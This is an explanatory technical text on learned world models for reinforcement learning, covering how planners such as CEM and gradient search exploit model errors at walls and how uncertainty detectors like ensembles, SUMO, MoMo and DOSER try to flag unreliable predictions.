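Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is close to 0 when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The first line therefore holds high values near ℓ_max and leaves low ones almost unchanged, while the second holds low values near the lower bound and leaves high ones almost unchanged. Training also adjusts the two bounds, with a small penalty that pulls them towards each other, so they settle near the lowest and highest variances needed to fit the training data. With bounds of −8 and −4, the standard deviations of 0.0009 and 2.7 in the example become about 0.018 and 0.14.

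Chua and colleagues found that bounding the variance helped significantly. The bounds prevent absurd values, but they can't make the variance reflect how wrong the model's prediction may be. The upper bound comes from recorded transitions, and for the full step from 4.5 the error is 0.5, well above 0.14. The bounds also leave the mean at 5.5.

Lutter and colleagues bounded the standard deviation in a similar way. They regard the lower bound as one of the main benefits of a Gaussian model in a deterministic environment, because the extra spread makes it harder for a planner to exploit the model's errors. In one task, an agent has to catch a ball on a string in a cup, and some plans made with the learned models still sent the ball through the top of the cup.

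The variance may be more reliable when the inputs are images. Kang and colleagues observed that it also drifts towards a constant, growing towards the variance of the single Gaussian that best fits all the training targets. In a corridor with recorded changes spread evenly between −1 and 1, that Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.58, so the true change of 0.5 would be within one standard deviation of the mean. This doesn't contradict the observations from PETS, whose inputs were short lists of numbers such as joint angles. At a wall, though, the growth in variance is probably as weak as the drift in the mean.

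A Gaussian process is a non-neural model that predicts from the recorded points, giving nearby ones more influence, and returns to a chosen prior mean and variance far from all of them. The kernel is the function that sets how influence fades with distance. With one noise-free recording and a standard kernel, the prediction one length scale away keeps 61% of the recorded value's difference from the prior mean. At three length scales it keeps about 1%, and the variance is almost back to its prior value. *Which Model to Trust* (2021) notes that the prior mean is often zero. If the model predicts changes in position, a zero mean implies by default that an untried action does nothing, as in Dyna-Q+. *Using Parameterized Black-Box Priors to Scale Up Model-Based Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) instead uses a simulator as the prior mean, so predictions far from real data fall back on the simulator,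 which may already contain the wall.

The length scale, which users normally fit to the data, determines what distance counts as far. On the open floor, a given action changes the position by the same amount everywhere, so the fitted length scale for position would probably be very long. Full steps from 2 would then count as close to a full step from 4.5, and the Gaussian process would predict about 5.5 with little uncertainty. Gaussian processes also model abrupt changes such as contact poorly, and their computing time grows with the cube of the number of recorded transitions.

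### Categorical outputs

Some world models represent a state by discrete codes and predict a probability for each possible code. This categorical output can put half its probability on "at 4" and half on "at 6" instead of averaging them to "at 5". A softmax computes the probabilities by exponentiating a score for each code and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Far from the data, the softmax can put nearly all the probability on one category. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that along almost any straight line outwards from the origin, a ReLU network's probability for one category tends to 1, under a mild condition on the weights. Every score eventually changes linearly along the line, so the gap between the top two keeps growing. With only two categories, a gap of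 2 at the edge of the data gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 88%. If the gap grows by 2 per unit of action, four units further out it is 10 and the probability is 99.995%. Networks built from functions that fade with distance from the training points return to equal probabilities instead.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it fits a stronger motor better than a full step from 4.5 or an image, whose pixel values have a fixed range. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with unfamiliar images and text, predictions drifted toward a cautious constant, the overall frequencies of the categories in the training data. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

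Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, compared discrete and continuous codes in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds. They recorded one million transitions from random walks and used them to train first an encoder, then a transition model. In the two harder environments, each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a different, randomly chosen one. To prevent averaging, the models had a random outcome code with 32 possible values, similar to the latent z.

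They then ran a chosen policy for 30 steps, 10,000 times in the real environment and 10,000 times in each model. At each step they measured the KL divergence between the real and predicted distributions of states, which is zero if the two match. In the environment with a wall across the middle, the agent in the continuous models rarely made it through the gap, and the divergence rose steadily from about step 14. In another environment, those models had trouble predicting that the agent would pick up a key and go through a door. The discrete model did better in both environments.

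Predicting that a gap is blocked is the opposite error to penetration. A random walk often bumps into walls but seldom finds the gap, so examples of free passage were rare or missing from the training data. Meyer and colleagues also showed that limited capacity was part of the cause. Their models for the walled environment had only 32 units in each of three hidden layers, and beyond a certain size the continuous and discrete models performed equally well. The discrete models' advantage at small sizes seems to come partly from the format of the codes. When two models received the same discrete information, one as one-hot vectors and the other as ordinary continuous vectors, the model given one-hot vectors was far more accurate.

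The preference for discrete codes has since weakened. Alonso and colleagues argued in 2024 that compressing images into such codes may lose details that matter to an agent. DIAMOND, which doesn't use them, set what was then the record on the Atari 100k benchmark for agents trained entirely inside a world model. Hansen and Wang's world model also uses continuous codes, and they attribute its errors mainly to gaps in the data. This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' result, because a larger network can learn a rare transition but has no examples of an absent one to learn from.

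### Untrained and ignored actions

Discrete actions usually enter a network as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. The first layer then effectively adds a separate set of weights for each action. Suppose the corridor's agent has buttons for left, right and jump, and the behaviour policy never pressed jump. Only transitions with a jump contribute to the gradient for the jump weights, so that gradient is zero and the weights keep their random initial values. Pressing jump in the model adds these values to the first layer. The result differs between training runs, so the predictions of an ensemble's networks will tend to differ, unlike when every network has learned x + a.

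Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights, would pull the jump weights towards zero. The model would then predict as if the agent had pressed no button, another input it never received in training.

The same can happen with continuous actions if one dimension is always zero in the data, because the gradient for its weights is multiplied by that zero. Hansen and Wang use tasks with 1 to 16 action dimensions, pad the shorter action vectors with zeros, and give the model a mask that marks which dimensions are in use. Some tasks use all 16, so every weight receives some training, though perhaps on a very different robot.

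A network can also ignore the action, meaning that the action barely affects its prediction, even when its action weights have been trained. If a careful agent always takes a full step left when it reaches 4.5, the rule "from 4.5, the agent moves to 3.5" fits the data as well as x + a does. But the rule also predicts 3.5 for a full step right, so the agent appears to retreat from the wall whatever it does.

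Recordings of skilled behaviour encourage this error because experts tend to choose the same action in the same situation. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) measure how much knowing the action improves a model's predictions. They prove that, for a given distribution of states and actions, this improvement can't exceed the information the action carries about the next state once the current state is known. If a corridor agent chooses equally often between two moves with different results, the limit is 1 bit per step. With a 95:5 split it is 0.29 bits, and if the agent always makes the same move it is zero.

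The theorem compares the two quantities on the same distribution, so it doesn't rule out good extrapolation. A model might learn x + a from narrow data and then predict other steps correctly, though learning this would improve its predictions on the training data very little. In Bateman and colleagues' experiments on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, world models mostly failed to extrapolate to the actions of a weaker policy. A model trained on 3,000 expert episodes recovered 26.7% of the pixels showing the robot's tip, and one trained on 300,000 recovered 27.5%.

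A model can also use past observations to predict the next state without using the action. If it is given several images of an agent walking right, it can predict the next position by continuing the movement. *Earth System World Model for What-If Simulations* (2026) describes the same risk in a model of land ecosystems, where the recent history and the weather are often enough to infer the next state.

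A model that ignores the action may still have low ordinary prediction error. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) change an action slightly, measure the true change Δ in the outcome and the predicted change Δ̂, and report ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖/‖Δ‖. A model that ignores the action has Δ̂ = 0, so its error is 1. They retrained the transition part of a released world model twice, once on 100,000 steps of successful demonstrations and once on 100,000 steps of demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The two models predicted states about equally well, but the one trained on noisy actions was about 16% better at predicting the effect of a changed action when pushing a cube, and about 48% better when inserting a peg. In a related check, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions and see whether the error rises.

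The type of output may also matter. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) compares two driving models by varying the steering input within its usual range. The rank correlation between the steering and the shift in the predicted scene was 0.81 for the diffusion model and −0.18 for the model that predicted the future directly. The diffusion result is weaker than it looks, because the shift was too small to count in 22 of the 40 test scenes.

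One way to guarantee a response is to build it into the network. In the ecosystem model, when the user specifies an action, the next value of the controlled variable is the current value plus a change decoded from that action alone, so the network can't infer the change from history. However, a model can respond strongly to actions and still predict their effects incorrectly, as Rule A does when it responds fully to every step, including the one that takes the agent through the wall.

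## How planners and policies select the model's errors

A transition model can be right about nearly every action and still mislead a planner, because the planner looks for the action sequence with the best predicted result. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the predicted cost of a sequence a as

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

Here c_real(a) is the cost of what would really happen, and ε(a) is the part of c(a) due to the model's error. In the mazes, the cost is usually the distance between the final state and the goal. The planner picks the sequence with the lowest c(a), which may be low because the sequence is good or because ε(a) is strongly negative.

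Suppose 300 sequences are equally good in reality and their errors are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner always picks the sequence with the lowest error, which is about −2.9σ on average for 300 sequences and −3.8σ for 9,000. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Jia and colleagues approximate its size for N sequences as σ√(2 ln N), which is strictly an upper bound and gives 3.4σ for 300. An error shared by every sequence does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

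The error at a wall is often much larger than random noise, and it always favours the same plans. Suppose the wall has a door off to one side, the agent stands at 4.5, and the goal is at 7, on the far side. The planner minimises the number of steps to the goal, which counts as 20 if the agent doesn't arrive. The route through the door takes 12 steps, and the model predicts this correctly. But a model that has learned rule A predicts that walking straight ahead takes 3 steps, when the real agent would get stuck and score 20. The planner therefore picks the straight route, even if the model is right about every other action sequence.

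The planner also only needs to sample such a route once. If 1% of random sequences cross the wall, a search over 10 sequences includes a crossing about 10% of the time, and a search over 300 includes one 95% of the time.

The model can also make the opposite error and leave out a door that exists. The planner then misses a good route, but its search doesn't favor plans that rely on the error. The agent may never discover the mistake because it doesn't try the route.

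### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) repeats this selection many times. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies a configuration in which CEM runs for 30 rounds. In each round it draws 300 action sequences, simulates them in the model and refits its Gaussian to the 30 with the lowest predicted costs. The Gaussian has a separate mean and standard deviation for every action in the sequence, and after the last round the planner returns the mean as its plan.

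If three of the first 300 sequences cross the wall and score best, they are 1% of the sample but 10% of the 30 that CEM keeps. The refitted Gaussian moves towards them, so more of the next 300 cross the wall. The Gaussian also narrows with each round, and CEM may eventually stop sampling the route through the door.

Averaging gives some protection against errors that depend on exact action values. If one sequence gets a wrongly low cost and its neighbours don't, it will have little influence on the mean of the 30. But a false path through a wall affects many similar sequences. Under rule A, any sequence that pushes far enough to the right gets across, so the neighbours score well too.

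A plan can fail because the search missed a good sequence, even when the model is accurate. Jia and colleagues separated search failures from model errors by giving the model a known solution to each failed problem and comparing the solution's predicted cost with those of CEM's candidates. On Wall, they scripted a route through the door that worked in all 64 tasks. In 19 of CEM's 25 failures, this route had a lower predicted cost than CEM's lowest-cost final candidate, so the planner would have chosen it if CEM had sampled it. The model may still have mispredicted CEM's failed plans in these cases, because CEM can settle on a false shortcut that scores almost as well as the real route.

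On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the known solution never had a lower predicted cost than CEM's candidates. When Jia and colleagues applied the cost function to images of the real outcomes, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the AUROC was 0.54 when they applied it to the model's predictions of the same outcomes. Averaging the 30 most relevant stretches of recorded actions, without the model's ranking, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among the recorded stretches solved at most 87.

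A planner can also fail because of its cost function, even when the model's predictions are good. In the TwoRoom study *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, the planner's cost was the squared distance between latent states. This cost was 4% lower for two positions on opposite sides of the wall than for two positions equally far apart in the same room. A replacement cost, which a small network learned from the number of steps between recorded images, was 24% higher across the wall. With the same transition model, the new cost raised success on distant goals from 26% to 98%.

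The replacement worked less well on another model with larger prediction errors, where a version of it reached only 34%. The learned cost function was receiving predicted states unlike those it had trained on. A simpler cost, the distance between positions decoded from the latent states, reached 70%.

### Following the gradient

Because a neural network is differentiable, a planner can also improve one action sequence instead of sampling many. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) describe the basic procedure in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. The planner starts with random actions, simulates them and calculates the predicted cost. It then works out how the cost would change with each action, shifts all the actions slightly to lower it, and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed.

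Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, split each of these shifts into two parts. If optimism is the true cost minus the predicted cost, then

−∇C_predicted = −∇C_true + ∇optimism

Following the first part improves the plan, while following the second only increases the model's error in the plan's favour. In the corridor, suppose the agent is at 4.5, the goal is at 7, and the cost is the squared distance from the goal. Rule A is correct for steps up to 0.5, so the predicted and real costs fall together. With any larger step the real agent stops at 5, so the true gradient is zero. At a step of 0.6, the cost predicted by rule A still falls at a rate of 3.8 per unit of step, entirely because of the model's error.

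Liu and colleagues measured the same divergence in an image-based version of AntMaze. Their planner took up to 90 gradient steps, and they executed its plans from 720 saved simulator states. The real distance from the current target, measured between latent states, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the optimism grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

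The same model was more reliable on actions closer to its training data. At 300 states, Liu and colleagues gave it eight recorded action sequences from similar situations, and it picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Among eight sequences produced by gradient search, it picked the best one 12% of the time. Its average optimism was 1.9 for the recorded sequences and 17.4 for the optimised ones.

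Liu and colleagues' planner works at three levels, and the upper levels set intermediate targets for the lower ones. In failed runs, 2.34% of the top-level targets were inside walls, compared with 0.89% in successful runs on the same tasks. Both figures are small, so targets inside walls probably account for only some of the failures. Liu and colleagues then trained a network on the recorded trajectories to propose actions for a given goal, and used the unchanged world model only to choose among the proposals. Success rose from 67.6% to 78.7%. Adding five gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the proposal, raised it to 89.1%. This suggests that a short gradient search is useful if it stays near familiar actions.

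CEM may be less prone to this problem than gradient search. On 50 PointMaze trajectories, Agrawal and colleagues found that the gap between real and predicted cost kept growing under gradient search but was practically absent under CEM. They suggest this is because gradient search moves smoothly out of the training distribution and because the model's cost surface is too uneven for gradients to guide the search well. Retraining the model on trajectories from the planner itself did not reduce the gap, so they conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause.

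### Policies and values learned from impossible states

Training a policy on rollouts also searches for actions with high predicted returns, but more slowly. Each update makes these actions more likely, including those whose returns the model overestimates. A planner that gets stuck at a wall can plan again from the new observation, but a fixed policy that has learned to walk into the wall will generally keep doing so.

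Many algorithms also learn a value function Q(s,a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Q-learning, a standard method, adjusts it after each transition:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the next action a′, r is the reward, α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount factor below 1. This update makes the value of one state depend on the value of the next. Dyna algorithms apply it to simulated transitions as well as real ones.

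Suppose all values start at 1, γ is 0.9, and a reward of 1 lies 20 steps to the agent's left. The correct value of setting off towards it is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. If the model predicts that a full step right from 4.5 leads to 5.5, the update moves the value of that step towards 0.9, because 5.5 still has its initial value of 1. The agent can never reach 5.5, so it never learns that there is no reward there. Bumping into the wall lowers the value of the step, but the next simulated transition raises it again.

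Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, called such estimates hallucinated values. They built BorderWorld, a 42 by 42 grid surrounded by cells that agents can't enter, and gave the agents a model whose only error was predicting that they could move into the border. All values started at 1. In runs of 250,000 steps, the three algorithms that updated the values of real states from those of simulated states soon stopped collecting much reward. Their values were high next to the border, where the agents kept trying to get out. Two algorithms that updated only from the values of real states avoided this problem.

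Aminmansour and colleagues built in both the flaw and the high starting values, so this experiment shows how harmful such errors can be but not how common they are. They also tested learned models on three standard tasks. The same three algorithms did worse than Q-learning without a model in Catcher and Puddleworld, but two of them beat it in Cartpole. These results are less direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the tests compared rewards and did not count impossible states.

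Like ROMI, the proposed algorithm simulates backwards from a real state. It adds up the predicted rewards along the way, so each update ends in a value that real experience can correct. Continuing to train the model during learning helped some of the other algorithms but doesn't reliably remove the problem. If a hallucinated value is too low, the agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct it. Values can also go uncorrected in real states that appear only as the last step of a rollout. Researchers call this the edge-of-reach problem.

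### Longer searches, worse plans

*DINO-WM* (2024) introduced a world model for planning in the features of a pretrained image network, and measured its success rate on 50 start and goal pairs in each of several tasks, including Wall and PointMaze. That success rate doesn't show whether the search, which uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), found a good plan and later discarded it. To check for this, Tian and colleagues executed CEM's current plan after every round, each time from the original starting state and without replanning.

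The study covered the released versions of DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWM, a world model trained directly from images. With DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of search and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. Extending the search to 60 rounds lowered the success rate to 0.28.

CEM found a successful plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some point in its 30 rounds, but its final plan failed on 64 of these. Tian and colleagues call this 52% the adversarial rate, after adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a classifier confidently mislabel them. On all 61 Wall problems where they could compare the two plans, the failed final plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one.

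Restricting actions to the range in the training data helped only partly. On Wall, it lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success to 0.52. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the rate stayed at 16%. Nearly all the actions there were already within that range, but the model mispredicted the result of combining them.

| Model and task | Planner | Problems solved at some point | Lost by the final plan |
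|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 122 | 52% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 137 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 152 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 104 | 14% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 7% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0% |

MPPI, the other planner that Tian and colleagues tested, averages all the sampled sequences, giving more weight to those with lower predicted costs. Of the 13 combinations tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The zero for PointMaze agrees with Agrawal and colleagues' result there. The results for Wall show that CEM's apparent robustness in PointMaze doesn't extend to every task.

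Replanning can hide the problem. The released procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to get worse. Ordinary CEM reached 0.88 when it planned a second time.

### Wrong labels on Wall

Tian and colleagues traced most of the Wall failures to a mistake in the released data, although the result resembles the corridor problem. In one example, the model predicts that the plan reaches the goal, but the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall. DINO-WM receives the agent's position as well as an image. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, with a normal validation loss, and underestimated by half how far an action would change the position. CEM then found plans with oversized actions that exploited this underestimate.

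Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised the success rate of CEM's final plan from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because on a set of 50 problems the same fine-tuning reached a success rate of 0.42 with the original labels and 0.84 with the corrected ones.

A planner can therefore exploit errors that come from wrong labels as well as from missing data. The training data had plenty of examples of ordinary steps across the floor, but their labels were wrong, and more recordings with the same labels would have taught the model the same mistake. Missing data may still have contributed, since limiting actions to the training range prevented some of the failures. The fall from 0.56 to 0.39 isn't evidence that DINO-WM predicts passage through walls. Other studies that use the released Wall data may have the same labelling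 problem.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues found that the predictions were little help in identifying failing plans, because the search had optimised them to look like successful arrivals. On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing from successful plans with an AUROC of only 0.51. In all but one of the failing plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

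One remedy, the round-trip check, tests whether the predicted states are consistent with the planned actions. An inverse-dynamics network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the action between them. If the planned actions are twice as large as the estimates, something is wrong with the prediction.

The world models in this study predict one state for every block of five actions, so two successive states don't determine the individual actions. In the open corridor, five steps of 0.2 and a single step of 1 followed by four of 0 both move the agent by 1. The check therefore infers only the sum of each block from the states. On TwoRoom, a network could predict the sums with an R² of 0.96, but its R² for the individual actions was −0.04, slightly worse than always guessing the average. Comparing individual actions would penalise good plans for differences that can't be inferred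 from the two states.

For each candidate plan, the check averages the squared mismatch r(a) over the blocks and adds it to the cost:

c_total(a) = c(a) + β · (SD of c / SD of r) · r(a)

The standard deviations are computed over the candidates in the current round and put the two terms on the same scale. Tian and colleagues chose the weight β from four values, using about 50 separate problems per task. Training the inverse network took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube. The check increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%.

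The check raised the final plan's success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, without correcting the labels. Stopping CEM at its best round would have given a success rate of 0.56, tripling the number of candidates gave 0.45, and penalizing disagreement among five predictors gave 0.61. The check also raised success on Cube from 0.64 to 0.79, and success for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall from 0.56 to 0.94.

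To see why the check worked, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from single rounds on Wall. With ordinary CEM, the difference in true cost between two candidates was 85% of the predicted difference in round 10, but only 44% in round 20. With the check, it was still 80% in round 20.

In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) introduced the idea of adding an inverse-dynamics check to the planning cost. Their method infers the action from each predicted transition, and they report better planning across four world models and six tasks. ACID and the round-trip check have the same target when a model predicts one state per action. Tian and colleagues also tried ACID's target, with their own inverse network, on models that predict in blocks. Without replanning, it raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.64. With replanning, it lowered success from 0.88 to 0.76, while the round-trip check reached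 0.89.

The round-trip check helps little where the planner rarely loses good plans. It brought no significant gain in the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and some scores fell, from 1.00 to 0.92 on PointMaze and from 0.67 to 0.52 for JEPA-WM on PushT. To find out whether a planner needs the check, one has to execute its plans after every round, which is easy in a simulator but slow and possibly dangerous on a robot. The sums suit tasks where actions add up to a movement. On Reacher, where the actions are joint torques, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41.

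The check also can't catch the basic error in the corridor. Rule A predicts that a full step right from 4.5 ends at 5.5. An inverse network trained on the same careful data would learn that the action equals the change in position, so it would infer a step of 1, which matches the plan. At a real wall, the check may even penalise a correct prediction, because a move from 4.5 to 5 could result from a step of 0.5 or any larger step.

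## Detecting unreliable predictions

Unlike the round-trip check, most detectors estimate whether the training data cover the query. They score each prediction before the agent acts, so a planner or policy can avoid those that score badly.

### Ensemble disagreement

The usual score is ensemble disagreement. Suppose K networks, trained on the same data, predict mean next states μ₁(s,a) to μ_K(s,a), and the average of these predictions is μ̄(s,a). The disagreement is their standard deviation:

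u(s,a) = √[ (1/K) Σ ‖μ_k(s,a) − μ̄(s,a)‖² ]

For example, if five networks predict 4.6, 4.9, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 for a button that never appears in the training data, their average is 5.1 and their disagreement u, the standard deviation, is 0.32. Some papers use the variance, u², which ranks predictions in the same order.

The score is low where every network has to fit many similar transitions, and often higher elsewhere.

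*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues, describes a method that takes much less compute than training a large world model five times. The method trains five small networks alongside a single copy of DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent. Each small network predicts the code of the next image from the current latent state and action, and the variance of their predictions is the uncertainty score. However, the large model could still be wrong where the small networks' predictions agree.

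The corridor shows a more basic problem. Suppose five networks have all learned x + a, with tiny differences, and predict 5.49, 5.50, 5.50, 5.50 and 5.51 for a full step right from 4.5. Their disagreement is about 0.006, but the agent really stops at 5, so each network is wrong by about 0.5. For any ensemble,

(1/K) Σ ‖μ_k − s′‖² = ‖μ̄ − s′‖² + u²

The left side is the networks' average squared error. On the right, the first term is the squared error of their average prediction, and only the second measures their disagreement. In this example, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0.00004.

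Adding more networks wouldn't help, because they would also learn x + a. More careful recordings would reduce the disagreement between the networks, but the error would stay at 0.5.

No score computed from only the model and the careful recordings can show whether the prediction of 5.5 is wrong, because a corridor without a wall could produce the same recordings, and 5.5 would be correct there. Such a score can still show that the data don't cover a step.

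An experiment in *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. An agent moves along a line from −10 to 10 in steps of up to 1 and tries to reach 0. The researchers made two datasets of 500,000 transitions by adding noise to the best action, up to ±0.05 in one and ±0.5 in the other. They then scored every combination of position and step. An ensemble of five networks often gave unseen actions scores as low as those of familiar ones.

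Wang and colleagues explain this as a failure to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. But the task has no obvious source of randomness and no obstacles, so a simpler explanation is that all five networks learned to add the step to the position. If so, the ensemble failed to detect unfamiliar actions but predicted their results correctly. If a wall blocked the step, networks that all applied this rule would make the same serious error, and their agreement would leave it undetected.

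### Variance, distance and reconstruction

MOPO, the offline method from the wall-lengthening experiment, uses the model's predicted variance instead of disagreement. Each network k in its ensemble outputs a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ_k, and the score is

max_k ‖Σ_k(s,a)‖_F

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Since the data don't determine a Gaussian's variance for an untried action, there is little reason to expect this score to rise there.

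Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VIPO*. They randomly picked 1,000 of 301,698 transitions from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They added all transitions whose states and actions were within 0.8 of one of these in every coordinate, forming a group of 49,952. They then deleted 0% to 100% of this group in steps of 10 percentage points, retrained the models each time, and averaged the score over the original 1,000 state-action pairs.

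MOPO's variance score hardly changed as the researchers deleted more data, but the same score rose steadily with VIPO, their own method. VIPO trains its model with an extra loss that penalises differences between the future rewards implied by the model and those estimated directly from the data. It isn't obvious why this makes the variance rise, because a deleted transition no longer contributes to either loss. The test also compared the scores with the amount of missing data, not with the model's actual errors, and it didn't include ensemble disagreement.

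Another approach is to measure the distance to the training data directly. *SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu et al., 2024) joins the state, the action and the predicted next state into one vector and finds the most similar recorded transition. The score is ln(d + 1), where d is the distance between the two. Computing it requires no training, and it can still detect a lack of data when several networks make the same error. However, the score depends on the units. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres would make a difference in position count 100 times as much relative to a difference in action.

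A density or energy model instead learns which state-action pairs are typical of the data. MoMo, a method by Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, computes

M(s,a) = exp(−λ ‖f(s,a) − t‖²)

where f is a neural network, t is a fixed target vector, and λ sets how sharply the score falls with distance from the target. Training raises M towards 1 for recorded pairs and lowers it for recorded states combined with random actions. This suits the corridor well. The random actions at 4.5 would include large steps to the right, so the network would learn to give them low scores.

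But the training includes no unfamiliar states, and Srinivasan and Knottenbelt acknowledge that the network can't extrapolate to them. MoMo therefore multiplies the scores along a rollout and stops when the product falls below a threshold, which is 0.95 for simulated running robots. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.96 after two steps and 0.94 after the third, where the rollout ends. Lower thresholds, which let rollouts stray further, led to lower returns. This suggests the score is useful, though the main experiments did not compare it with actual prediction errors.

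Methods based on reconstruction error use a network that learns to restore its input from partial information. An autoencoder, for example, compresses its input and then tries to recover it, usually less accurately when the input is unlike its training data. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder on the latent states of the world model DINO-WM and used it to score each state that DINO-WM predicts during planning.

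DOSER, the method in *Beyond Penalization*, applies the same idea to actions. It adds noise to an action, then removes it with a diffusion model that was trained on the recorded actions and is given the current state. The score is the distance between the original action and the restored one. At 4.5, the careful agent never moved more than 0.3 to the right, so the diffusion model would tend to turn a noisy full step into a much smaller one. A second diffusion model scores states in the same way.

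| Score | Input | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | State and action | Spread of the predictions | Training and running several networks |
| Predicted variance | State and action | Largest variance in the ensemble | Almost nothing if the models are already Gaussian |
| Distance to data (SUMO) | State, action and predicted next state | Distance to the most similar recorded transition, on a log scale | Storing the dataset and searching it for every prediction |
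| Energy model (MoMo) | State and action | Number from 0 to 1, with 1 for familiar pairs | One extra network; training takes about 25% longer than with MBPO, a standard model-based method |
| Autoencoder error | Predicted state | Reconstruction error | One extra network, run once for every predicted state |
| Diffusion error (DOSER) | State and action, or a state alone | Reconstruction error | Two diffusion models, each needing one pass per score |

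### When the predicted state is familiar

Checking only the predicted state can miss a wall crossing. Suppose the corridor dataset also includes recordings of a second agent, which started to the right of the wall and never moved left of 5.2. The rule x + a fits both sets of recordings. For a full step right from 4.5, it predicts 5.5, a position the second agent visited many times. An autoencoder trained on these data would reconstruct that position accurately.

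The rest of the imagined route looks normal too, so the crossing may be the only suspicious transition in a 30-step plan. A detector that averages its scores over the whole plan may miss the crossing, even if it scores actions as well as states. Nearly all the failing plans that Tian and colleagues studied on Wall also ended in predicted states that looked familiar.

Scoring predicted states can still help when bad predictions look strange. Jing and Boularias tested their detector in three simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves grains, a rope or a cloth. They deliberately used small datasets, such as 100 five-frame trajectories for the cloth. The planner added the weighted reconstruction errors to the objective it minimized. Across five scenes per task, the final distance from the goal arrangement fell by 7% for the grains, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth.

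Those figures use the best of four weights for each task. For the cloth, the distance was 9.2 without the detector and 7.4, 5.4, 8.2 and 6.1 as the weight increased. Every weight helped, but the uneven pattern suggests that five scenes are too few to measure the size of the benefit. For the grains, the smallest weight made the result worse. None of the tasks had a wall with familiar states on both sides.

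DOSER does check the action, but then uses the predicted next state to decide whether to reward or penalise it. If an action is unfamiliar, DOSER predicts the next state for both that action and the best familiar action. It rewards the unfamiliar action if its predicted next state is familiar and has an estimated value at least as high as that of the familiar action's next state. Otherwise, it penalises the action. Suppose the goal is at 7. A full step right from 4.5 is unfamiliar, but its predicted next state, 5.5, is familiar and close to the goal, so DOSER would probably reward the agent for pushing against the wall.

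Wang and colleagues prove a bound on how far DOSER's policy can fall short of the best one, but the bound depends on the transition model's largest error over all state-action pairs. In the corridor, this error is as large as it can be because the model assigns probability 1 to a position that the agent can't reach. Wang and colleagues also list DOSER's reliance on the transition model as a limitation.

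Scoring the state-action pair, or the whole transition, avoids the specific mistake of trusting a familiar destination. If the recordings are dense on both sides up to 4.8 and down to 5.2, the distances for the full step from 4.5 are:

- **Predicted state alone:** almost 0, because the second agent often visited 5.5.
- **State and action:** about 0.5. The most similar recorded pair is a step of 0.65 from 4.15.
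- **Whole transition:** about 0.86, and equally far from the recordings on either side.

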